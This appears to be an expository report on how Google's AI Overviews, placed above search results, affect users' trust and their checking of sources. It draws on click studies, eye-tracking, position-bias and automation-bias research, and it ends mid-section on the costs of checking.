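# How placing AI answers above search results affects trust and source checking

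## AI answers on the results page, and what counts as trust and checking

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search query and that the search engine shows on its results page. Google's version, the AI Overview, is probably the one most people have seen. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a Google figure of more than 2 billion users. The AI Overview usually appears above all the organic results, which are the ranked, unpaid links. Critics worry that people who find a finished answer there will believe it too readily and stop checking it against a source. That worry is hard to assess without knowing what the page looks like, which changes from month to month, and what counts as checking an answer.

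### The page as a user meets it

When someone types a question into Google on a desktop computer, an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, often appears above the organic results. If the text is long, Google hides the rest behind a "Show more" button. Links to sources appear in the text or on cards beside it. Longer answers push the organic results further down the page. Xu and colleagues found Google's sponsored links above the AI Overview on some pages.

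The number of sources visible without clicking or tapping depends on the device. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the layout in April 2025. Desktop pages then highlighted up to three sources, with a "Show all" button for the others, while a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". If desktop and phone users check the same answer at different rates, the reason might therefore be the layout rather than their opinion of AI.

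In November, Schwartz reviewed a document in which Google describes how it produces these answers (*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, 2026). Google's system first takes the ranked results for the query, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from those pages to the model. The model may also run related searches to cover different parts of the question. It then writes the answer from what it has retrieved and links to pages as evidence for claims in the text.

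The pages cited in an AI answer are often missing from the search results below it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared individual web addresses and found less overlap. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the answer's citations or the organic results appeared in both. A reader who compares the answer with the results below it is therefore looking mostly at pages the answer doesn't cite.

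AI Overviews appear by default. Grossman and colleagues point out that users can remove one from a single search by adding "-AI" to the query or switching to the "Web" tab.

### From snippets to AI Overviews

Google answered questions on its results page long before it used language models to write the answers. Chapekis and colleagues note that summaries and snippets have been a growing part of its results pages for over a decade. Some were direct answers, such as a sum or tomorrow's weather, and others were featured snippets, which are passages Google copied from one web page and placed above the links. A featured snippet shows the source's own words, but an AI Overview blends several sources into new wording, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which page a claim came from, or whether any page makes it.

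Google made AI Overviews part of its default search page in the United States in May 2024 (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*). It had first tested the feature in Search Labs, its programme for experiments, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, which presents the links as a way to "dig deeper". In the early months, some answers recommended eating rocks or gluing cheese to pizza. Google responded by using less satire and fewer user posts as source material, among other restrictions reported by 9to5Google. Google said it already had guardrails for news, such as aiming not to show AI Overviews on hard news topics.

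None of this slowed the expansion of AI answers much. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found AI Overviews in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. Google also introduced AI Mode, a separate conversational page where the AI answer replaces the ranked list. It began as an experiment, but by May 2026 Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* called it a major part of Google's core experience.

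Several smaller changes in autumn 2026 bear directly on source checking. Schoon (2026), in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*, reported that at the end of August Google was opening some AI Overviews in full, with no "Show more" step. This pushes the organic results further down. By 11 November, Google was doing the same for all definition searches, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*.

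Google's handling of the citation cards was more erratic. In late September it tested putting them below the answer instead of beside it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Testing Citations Cards At Bottom Again*). In mid-October it announced more prominent source links, which Diaz (2026), in *Only the facts*, presented as a help to users who want to fact-check. Two weeks later it tested removing the cards from desktop pages altogether (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*). By 17 November the cards were back, with three fully visible where earlier versions had faded out all but the first. *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards* (Schwartz, 2026) shows the change in before-and-after screenshots.

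Two other changes matter for anyone reading the research. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) documented that in October the words "AI Overview" went missing from some desktop answers but stayed on the mobile version. People who don't know that a machine wrote an answer may trust the answer, but they can hardly be said to trust AI. Around the start of November, Google also moved the AI Overview for many brand names, including Apple and Zillow, into the right-hand column. These had previously appeared at the top or in the middle of the main results (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column*). AI answers therefore usually appear at the top, but not always, so a study can in principle separate the effect of the answer from the effect of its position.

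The data from March 2025 are dated because Google has rearranged the results page several times since then. The finding that people rarely used the citation links applies to the links as they looked at the time.

### How often the answer appears

Published estimates run from under 14% of searches to about two thirds. Most of the spread comes from which searches the researchers counted.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the closest thing to a direct record of what people see. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a browser extension that logged each results page as it loaded. AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, or 41% in the later version of the paper that *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) discusses. The participants all used Chrome on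 a desktop and had to show a fair amount of recent browsing to qualify, so they are not a cross-section of the public.

| Count by | Searches counted | When | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everything a panel of 900 US adults searched for on Google | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | A fixed set of 12,000 queries, US results | 2025 | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 queries from real users | December 2025 | 51.5% |
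| Agarwal and Sen | Volunteers' own desktop searches | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

The Pew panel is the most representative sample of people here, but its 18% figure may not match what each panelist saw. The researchers had the addresses of the pages their panelists visited in March and fetched those pages themselves on 10 and 11 April, so the figure describes what Google returned for those searches some weeks later.

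Trending queries have the lowest rate of AI Overviews, partly because few of them are phrased as questions. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview on 64.7% of trending queries phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest. With an overall rate of 13.7%, those figures imply that only about one trending query in thirteen was a question. Grossman and colleagues built a benchmark of 11,500 queries, including the 5,000 in the table. Questions make up 36% of the full benchmark, and AI Overviews appeared on 65.6% of all its queries. If the trending sample had the same share of questions, its overall rate would have been roughly 29%, so wording explains some of the gap but not most of it.

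Much of what remains is probably news. People search for a name or a match because something has just happened, and Google says it tries not to show AI Overviews for hard news. Grossman and colleagues also ran a separate set of trending queries and got an AI Overview for 8.1% of them, so the low figure is unlikely to be a quirk of one team's software. But their political queries produced one 93.8% of the time, while Xu and colleagues saw much lower rates on politically sensitive topics. The most likely explanation is that trending political searches are mostly about the day's events and Grossman and colleagues' political queries were not, though neither team tested this.

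The phrasing of a search affects whether an AI answer appears, even when the subject stays the same. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 questions and shortened each to keywords, changing "when was the first cell phone call made" to "first cell phone call", for example. AI Overviews appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. People who type full sentences will therefore see more AI answers than people who type keywords, and Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may be more exposed for this reason.

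Google's decisions also affect how often AI answers appear. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and the US share with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, Google's system must have changed. For Covid queries, the worldwide share rose from 1% to 66%. The choice of queries also makes a large difference, since even the 2024 US share of 42% is more than double the share in the Pew panel's 2025 searches. Without knowing how the searches were sampled, readers can learn very little from a percentage about how often an ordinary person sees an AI Overview.

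### Trust, reliance and checking

In this report, trust means a person's belief that an answer is accurate, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance means that a person acts on the answer, whether or not they say they trust it. Checking means testing a claim in the answer by opening a source or comparing the claim with other results on the page.

Suppose five people with three-day-old cooked rice search for how long it keeps in the fridge, and the AI Overview gives four days. The first believes the answer and eats the rice. The second has read about AI mistakes and would rate the answer two out of five in a survey, but is hungry and eats the rice anyway, relying on the answer while trusting it very little. The third finds the answer believable and sees the same figure in the snippets of two food-safety sites, so has checked it without clicking on anything. The fourth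 clicks a citation because the page also has a recipe for fried rice, and never looks for the figure. Only the fifth opens the cited page to check whether it gives four days.

The first three look identical in a browsing log because each is a zero-click search, in which the user opened no outside website from the results page. The fourth and fifth also look identical to each other, although the user tested something in only one of them.

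Checks also differ in which errors they can catch. Opening the cited page shows whether it supports the claim, but the page may be wrong. Comparing snippets from other sites can expose a bad source, but it can't show whether the AI Overview reported its sources accurately.

People may check sources less when an AI answer appears above the search results because of position bias, the tendency to look at and choose higher-placed items more than their quality warrants, or automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Either bias could reduce checking without changing people's trust ratings, so a survey that finds trust unchanged doesn't show whether people check less.

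### What a click records

Most of the large studies count clicks, because a browser can log them. Agarwal and Sen asked participants at the start how much they trusted AI-generated information online, logged their clicks and scrolling for two weeks, and then asked how satisfied they had been with their searches. The trust question was about AI-generated information in general, not any particular answer, and the log doesn't show why people opened a page. Their finding that AI Overviews reduce clicks could therefore mean that checking fell a lot, or hardly at all if most of the lost clicks came from people who wanted something like a recipe rather than to check an answer.

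Chapekis and colleagues had no direct record of clicks, so they inferred them from the next address each panelist visited. If the address matched one of the first three sources in the AI Overview, they counted a click on a citation. If it matched a link on the first page of results, they counted a click on a result. If it matched neither, they recorded that the panelist had left Google for another site. A panelist who expanded the list and opened the fifth source would fall into that last group unless the same page also ranked among the results. So might someone who clicked a link that had dropped off the results page by the time the researchers fetched the page in April. The researchers also counted leaving the browser for five seconds or more as ending the session, which would include switching to another app to look up the claim.

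Search companies have struggled with searches that end without a click because the results page has already met the need, which engineers call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) notes that a click, or the lack of one, can mean different things, and trains a model on complete search sessions judged by human reviewers to tell successful abandonments from failed ones. The method distinguished between them in sessions it had not seen before. However, it measures success, and a person can leave a search satisfied with a false answer they never checked.

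More detailed recording could help distinguish the third rice-eater from the first. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for laboratory studies that records scrolling, the text under the cursor, switches between tabs and any AI summary on the page. It might show the third rice-eater's cursor pausing over two snippets with the same figure, though a researcher would still have to ask why they paused.

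## The case that the top position makes people check less

The argument that AI answers discourage checking rests on position bias, which search researchers studied with ranked links, and automation bias, which psychologists studied in simulated cockpits. Researchers documented both biases long before AI answers existed. An AI answer usually comes first on the page and comes from a machine, so both should make people more likely to accept it.

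Geri Gay, a communication researcher at Cornell University, said students had grown so used to the first couple of results that they didn't think to look further down (*Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007). Gay advised that "you still need to look at other sources". Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, said pilots defer to computers partly because people like to take short cuts (*Safety in Avionics*, Aviation Today, 2000).

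Neither discussed AI answers, which could make the problem worse in one respect. People can accept an AI answer without opening even the one source they would have opened by blindly clicking the first link.

### People favour what comes first

Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, gave undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google and tracked their eyes. They recruited 36 students and got complete eye data from 26, covering 397 queries. The students took under eight seconds on average to pick a result. They spent almost the same time looking at the first two results but clicked the first far more often. Only one student clicked the seventh result, which often fell just below the bottom of the screen.

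The students may have preferred Google's first result because it was better than the second, or because Google put it first. To find out which, Joachims, Granka and colleagues secretly changed the ranking (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). Their software intercepted each results page and showed one group Google's normal order, another the top two results swapped, and a third the whole list reversed. They recruited 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16, six in the normal group and five in each of the others. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

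Separate judges then ordered the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. Adding the normal and swapped groups together gives a fairly clear picture. When the judges rated the top two results equally and a student clicked only one of them, it was the first one 20 times out of 24. When the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the first 15 times and only the second 9 times. (In many searches they clicked neither.)

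When the list was reversed, students only partly followed the better results to their new positions. The average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same results as before in a list of ten, the average would have been about 8.3, so the shift was roughly a quarter of what it could have been. Students did react to the poorer ranking, scanning more results and clicking less often.

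*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported that students examined a degraded ranking more closely but still succeeded less often. According to the Cornell Daily Sun, they spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over the reversed list and 6.5 seconds looking over the normal one. Of the early findings, this comes closest to the worry about AI answers, because the students seem to have sensed a problem without managing to correct for it.

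These three papers probably describe only two groups of students. Granka and colleagues and the first phase of Joachims and colleagues' study both report 19 men and 15 women with a mean age of 20.3. The newspaper's account of Pan and colleagues' experiment matches the second phase of Joachims and colleagues' study, including the 22 students and the three versions of the page. Much of the best-known evidence therefore seems to come from fewer than 60 Cornell undergraduates.

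But *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) found the same bias among 30 science students in Dublin. They answered computing questions on an imitation of Google that showed some result lists in reverse order. The most relevant result got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. The tenth-ranked result went from 2% in its usual place to 41% at the top. Another 14 students, who saw the same kinds of results in random order and ranked them, largely agreed with Google about which were best, so people could evidently tell good results from poor ones when the order gave them no hint.

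A later replication supports the argument less. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the three-version design with 25 German students in April 2016. Position still influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. When the best result was at the bottom, about half of them clicked it, compared with the 10% of first clicks it got in Dublin.

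Two features of the study make that difference less certain. Most of the German students were taking library or information courses, which may have taught them to search carefully. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but someone who has just clicked a result and found the answer there may well rate it as more relevant, which would make relevance look more important than it was. The safest reading is that position reliably affects what people look at, while its effect on what they choose varies more with the person and the task.

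Joachims and colleagues called the preference for the first result "trust bias". They inferred it from clicks and did not ask the students how much they trusted Google, so they measured something closer to reliance. Keane and colleagues offer another explanation, satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that seems good enough. They cite earlier work by two members of their team that found the same bias in plain text lists, where trust in a search engine is a less obvious explanation. The distinction matters for AI answers because people could stop at one that seems good enough without thinking it especially accurate.

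### Separating looking from choosing

Search researchers use a simple model to separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits the idea to Richardson and colleagues and its formal version to Craswell and colleagues. A person has to look at a result, which the model calls examining it, and also find it worth choosing:

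P(click at rank k) = P(examined at k) × P(chosen if examined)

Suppose 90% of searchers examine a food-safety page in the results, and 40% of those who examine it click. Then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of searchers click the page. If an AI answer pushes the page down so that only 50% examine it, the share who click falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, a drop of almost half, even though searchers' opinion of the page hasn't changed.

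Position can also affect how people judge a result. The students in Granka and colleagues' study looked at the top two results about equally but clicked the first much more, so a difference in viewing can't explain the gap. Either the first result was better or the students favored it because of its position, and the swap experiment suggests that position had some effect. An AI answer at the top might benefit in both ways, with people seeing less of what is below it and judging the answer more generously.

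The simplest version of the model assumes that whether people examine a result depends only on its rank. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) tested several versions by altering a major search engine's rankings and recording the clicks. Models in which attention fades down the page, or in which some users click the first result indiscriminately, fitted poorly. The best fit for the early ranks was a "cascade" model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they see something worthwhile.

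In a cascade model, people read search results from the top down and stop when one satisfies them. If three results each satisfy 40% of the people who reach them, everyone sees the first, 60% see the second and 36% see the third. Placing an answer that satisfies half of all searchers above them reduces those figures to 50%, 30% and 18%. Every source loses half its readers, even one that would have shown the answer to be wrong.

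Granka, Feusner and Lorigo's *Eyetracking in Online Search*, a review of the early eye-tracking research, reports that people viewed results strictly in rank order only about a fifth of the time. But they looked at only three or four results per page on average, and went beyond the first ten in fewer than 5% of cases. The review also describes how boxed answers and sponsored links extended the "golden triangle", the area at the top left of the page where people look most, to include the extra text.

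Lower placement can also stop people from finding what they need. In Guan and Cutrell's *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people took longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the first page, partly because they rarely looked there. Their success rate fell more when they wanted a piece of information than when they wanted a particular website. A correction to an AI answer would often be on a page that is also several results down.

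Clicks alone don't show whether people failed to see a result or saw it and passed over it. Wang and Pregibon (2010), in *User browsing models*, used data on sponsored results to challenge the habit of attributing all differences in clicks to whether people looked at a result. A fall in clicks below an AI answer is therefore consistent with the view that position discourages checking, but showing the mechanism requires eye-tracking or some other record of attention.

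### People search less once a machine has answered

Position bias would apply to anything at the top of the page, but automation bias is also relevant when the top item is a machine's conclusion. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues on the two kinds of error that automation bias causes.

People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it. Someone looking up how to store leftover rice would make an omission error if they never learned to cool it quickly because the AI answer left that out. They would make a commission error if they accepted a storage time that was too long when a snippet further down gave the right one.

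Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a study with the same design and figures. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

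The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

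The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. In a survey, they would have seemed healthily sceptical, even though they followed most of the bad advice. This is probably the best evidence for treating trust in AI answers separately from reliance on them.

Aviation Today describes a similar gap among pilots. In simulated flights, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said an alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

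But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. AI answers might likewise leave people better informed on most questions but less able to notice when an answer is wrong. Evidence of automation bias therefore doesn't show that people would be better off without automation.

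Skitka gave several explanations besides people's preference for short cuts. People may treat the computer as a teammate, and they put less effort into tasks they share. They may also defer to the computer as an authority. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes a passage in which Skitka and colleagues concluded that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding other diagnostic information.

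Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Most people using a search engine know much less about their question than a radiologist knows about mammograms.

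According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people using prescribing software make fewer commission errors when they verify more, for example by opening drug references. Prompts to verify and training about the bias have had little success. Some people open the right information and still make the error, apparently because they don't take in what they're looking at. A searcher might likewise open a page that contradicts an AI answer and still believe the answer.

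More accurate software also tends to make automation bias worse, because people get used to its being right. Greater accuracy can still reduce how often readers accept false answers. Suppose an AI answer is wrong 10% of the time, half of its readers check it, and a check always exposes an error. Readers then accept a false answer 5% of the time. If the error rate falls to 4% and only one reader in ten still checks, they accept a false answer 3.6% of the time. However, 90% of readers now accept any given false answer, up from 50%.

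### From first read to believed

Position bias and automation bias explain why someone might not look past the AI answer, but proponents use anchoring and primacy to explain why someone who does read the other results might still believe it.

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information when making a judgement. If the AI answer gives four days as the storage time for cooked rice and a snippet further down gives one, even a reader who compares the two may start from four and adjust only part of the way, perhaps to three, which gives the AI answer too much weight.

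Primacy makes people more likely to remember what they read first and to base decisions on it. A reader who noticed the disagreement in the morning may remember only "four days" when deciding about dinner.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* that an AI summary at the top of the page can serve as both an anchor and a shortcut, since it condenses a complicated debate into a conclusion that takes little effort to use. In their experiment, summaries at the top of the page shifted people's attitudes more than summaries in the middle. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* proposes the same process among teachers. A teacher who first sees a report that an essay is "87%" AI-written may read the essay with that number in mind.

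If anchoring is strong, getting people to open more sources would only partly solve the problem, because it would also matter whether they read a source before or after the AI answer. A log of the pages they opened might not show this order.

### What to expect if the argument is right

If the top position makes people check less, they should look at fewer organic results when an AI answer is above them than when there is no answer, or when the same answer is lower down or off to the side. Both comparisons are necessary. Removing the answer changes both the content of the page and its layout, so a difference in the first comparison could come from either.

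Clicks on organic results should fall too. Citation links are harder to explain because they appear with the answer, near the top of the page. Position bias alone should produce many clicks on them, certainly more than on links further down. If people ignore them, as the early browsing data suggest, something else must explain it, such as automation bias or simply having no need to click.

The argument gives no firm prediction about trust. Higher accuracy ratings for top-placed answers would support it, because anchoring should make people rate an answer as more accurate when it comes first. Unchanged ratings would be only weak evidence against it, given how the flight-simulator students behaved.

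The most demanding test of the argument is whether people catch errors. Researchers could put a false claim in an AI answer and the correct information in the search results, then vary where the answer appears. If the argument is right, people should accept the false claim more often when the answer is at the top, and those who compare it with other sources should accept it less often. If people caught the error equally often wherever the answer appeared, that would be strong evidence against the argument, even if putting the answer at the top sharply reduced clicks.

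### From ranked links and cockpits to AI answers

This argument is limited because most of the evidence comes from people doing a different task. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, say that findings from ordinary results pages don't directly apply to pages with AI answers, although they found that the top left still gets the most attention. In the ranking experiments, people were choosing which page to read. People who pick the first link are guessing where the answer will be, and if they guess wrong, they can go back and try another. With an AI answer, people are deciding whether to believe something they have already read. They may be more careful, or less careful because nothing prompts them to continue.

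The students in the flight simulator had to keep steering the whole time, and a gauge warning disappeared after ten seconds. Someone searching at home can take as long as they like, so the experiment may exaggerate how often searchers would miss an error. But checking was also easier in the simulator, because the students could glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate. A searcher has to find and read another page, which may itself be wrong. The 65% from the simulator therefore can't be reliably turned into an estimate for AI answers.

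*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, published in 2026, cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. This suggests that the bias isn't limited to older machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that language models strengthen it, because fluent and confident wording can make an answer seem more certain than is warranted, but none of the studies in that review tested this directly. The physician study also doesn't isolate the effect of position, which would require showing people the same answer in different places on the page.

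## The case that people click less because they already have what they need

Someone who searches for the date of the next full moon and reads it at the top of the page has no reason to click anything. Google uses this example to defend AI Overviews, arguing that they mostly remove website visits people didn't need to make. If Google is right, a fall in clicks could mean search has improved, and people who skip the sources may be making a sensible choice rather than showing a bias.

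### Google's account of the missing clicks

Liz Reid, the vice-president in charge of Google Search, gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, August 2025). She wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year, and that "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly go back to the results, had risen slightly. She said people were searching more and asking longer questions. They might stop at the AI answer when they wanted a quick fact, but they still clicked to explore a topic or buy something. Reid added that traffic was moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, so some sites could lose visitors while the total held steady.

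Reid later called the lost visits "bounced clicks" in an October 2025 newspaper interview and "bounce clicks" on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss*. Reid claims that people who would have opened a page, picked up one fact and gone straight back now get the fact from the AI Overview, while people who want to read at length still click.

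*Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Reid's statement in November 2026 that people want "AI and the web". Reid said AI can easily replace a page that exists only to give the time zone in Japan, but that people who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still want to hear from other people.

Google made a similar argument before it had AI Overviews. When critics said that most Google searches ended without a click to a website, Google replied in *Google Search sends more traffic to the open web every year* that many searchers had reworded their query, phoned a business, opened an app or only wanted a score or a forecast. With AI Overviews, the same defence has to cover questions with longer and less certain answers.

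### Which claims came with numbers

Google has published very little data to support this. Reid's 2025 post contains no percentages, and the Pixel Envy blog post *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that Reid didn't explain what "relatively stable" means. Search Engine Journal found no supporting data in the two interviews. In July 2026 Google said its AI features were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week, but Search Engine Journal noted that Google gave no baseline or method.

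Google did give a figure for search usage. In May 2025 it said that AI Overviews had increased usage by over 10% in its biggest markets for the types of queries that show them, the trade publication MediaPost reported. If those searches rose by 10% and the clicks from them stayed level, clicks per search would fall by about 9%. Google's claim that total clicks are stable could therefore be true even if people click less often on each search.

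Google made its most specific claim about clicks on 1 December 2026, when it started showing site owners how many clicks they get from AI features. It said that 50% of the sites that appear in AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Schwartz (2026) quotes the claim in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* and says he chuckles at such statements. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) shows that the reports introduced in June covered how often a site's links appeared but not whether anyone clicked them.

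The other half of those sites presumably get the same rate or a lower one. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that the combined click-through rate for ten sites was less than half as high from AI features as from web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that Google's claim didn't hold for most of the sites examined, but warned that they weren't a fair sample. Neither result contradicts Google's figure, which counts every site equally, whatever its size. Wilson-Beales also points out that the new reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

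We still couldn't learn much about checking from better data on "quality clicks". Suppose someone reads in an AI Overview that cooked rice keeps for four days, opens a food-safety page, sees the same figure and goes back after eight seconds. They have checked the answer, but this probably isn't a quality click by Reid's definition. Another Google page, for advertisers, describes higher-quality clicks as ones where Google finds users are more likely to spend time on the site, and the eight-second check would score poorly on that measure too. If AI Overviews remove bounce clicks, some of those clicks may be checks.

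Average click quality can also rise even if the number of useful visits stays the same. If 40 of every 100 clicks are bounces and 20 of those disappear, the share of quality clicks rises from 60% to 75%, although there are still 60 of them. Reid's claim that the number of quality clicks has gone up slightly is stronger, and it most needs a published figure.

### Good abandonment before AI answers

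The evidence is better for the general idea that people can leave a results page satisfied without clicking. Three Google researchers, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They argued that search engineers, who used to treat a search without a click as a failure, were often mistaken.

Li and colleagues sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from Google's logs in autumn 2008, covering the United States, Japan and China. They counted a search as abandoned if the person neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They then read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind it. In the United States, they answered yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned mobile searches and 31.8% of abandoned desktop searches. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for desktop searches in Japan.

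These are upper limits, because the results page people saw was often less than ideal. When the researchers looked at Google's real results, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the promising mobile cases and 56% of the desktop ones. As a simple average of the three countries, that is about 32% of all abandoned mobile searches and 14% of abandoned desktop searches, so most people who left without clicking in 2008 had probably not found what they wanted.

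The researchers were guessing at people's intentions, and gave an example of how they could be wrong. One researcher had searched for "iupui" on a phone during a basketball game to find out which university was playing, and read the name on the results page. The team would have assumed someone typing this wanted the university's website.

Results pages can now meet many more needs. Li and colleagues judged that no results page could reasonably answer "how to ace an amazon phone interview", because the searcher would need to read more than a snippet could hold. An AI Overview can now give several paragraphs of advice. Good abandonment is therefore almost certainly more common than it was in 2008, though longer answers also leave more room for mistakes.

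Other researchers asked searchers whether they were satisfied. *Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Diriye and colleagues in which people abandoned 22% of their queries and were satisfied in 38% of those cases, or about 8% of all queries. Direct answers seem to help. Gleason and colleagues also report that in a study of mobile searches, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016), people credited direct answers for 56% of the searches that satisfied them without a click. *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail* (2012) tested answers to less common questions on 361 people. With these answers, people rated the search results higher and were better able to get what they needed without clicking.

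### How direct answers change clicks

In *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, Chilton and Teevan looked for signs of satisfied searchers in a week of Bing logs from August 2010, covering more than 200 million queries. People who saw a dictionary definition at the top of the page rarely clicked on it, and they clicked on the search results alone about 30% as often as the average for the 15 kinds of answer in the study. Chilton and Teevan concluded that the definitions were meeting people's needs and taking clicks from the results. But they compared definitions with other kinds of answer, not with the same searches without an answer, so the difference may be because people looking up a word click less anyway.

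Time-zone answers fit the pattern less well. They had no links, but people who saw one clicked on the search results about a third more often than average. The time in another time zone is close to Reid's own example of a fact nobody needs a web page for. Chilton and Teevan suggest treating clicks on the results as a sign that this kind of answer fell short, but someone checking the time on another site would also click on a result.

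Satisfied people may not click on anything, so Chilton and Teevan proposed looking at whether they come back for the same kind of answer. Reid told Bloomberg that Google also watches whether people search more often. But people who never find out that an answer was wrong have no reason to stay away.

Gleason and colleagues come closer to measuring how an answer affects clicks. Their data were 477,485 results pages, collected from the browsers of 1,756 volunteers between April and December 2020. They paired very similar queries, one with a direct answer at the top of the results page and the other with an ordinary link there, and adjusted for other differences. Direct answers reduced the share of searches with a click by 12.1 percentage points, and featured snippets by 6.5.

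Before the matching and adjustment, the gap for direct answers was 37 points. Much of it probably came from the kinds of questions people asked, since people who want a quick fact are less likely to click no matter what the page shows. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only 345 close pairs of searches remained for direct answers. Still, they suggest that Google is partly right about why people don't click, and that an answer on the page stops some people who would otherwise have clicked.

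People also took 10.9 seconds longer to move on from pages with a direct answer. They might have used that time to compare the answer with the snippets below, which would count as checking. But the measurement ran until they opened another page, for up to five minutes, so it would also have included any time they spent away from the screen after reading the answer.

In an experiment summarised by Gleason and colleagues, McMahon and colleagues removed boxes containing information from Wikipedia, and the rate of visits to Wikipedia rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. People also thought the information in the boxes came from Google, and they can hardly decide whether another source is worth opening if they don't realise there is one.

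### When a check is worth the time

Even someone who knows that AI answers can be wrong may be right not to check one. Whether a check is worth making depends on four things:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong
- d, the chance that checking reveals the error
- L, the loss from acting on the error
- c, the cost of checking

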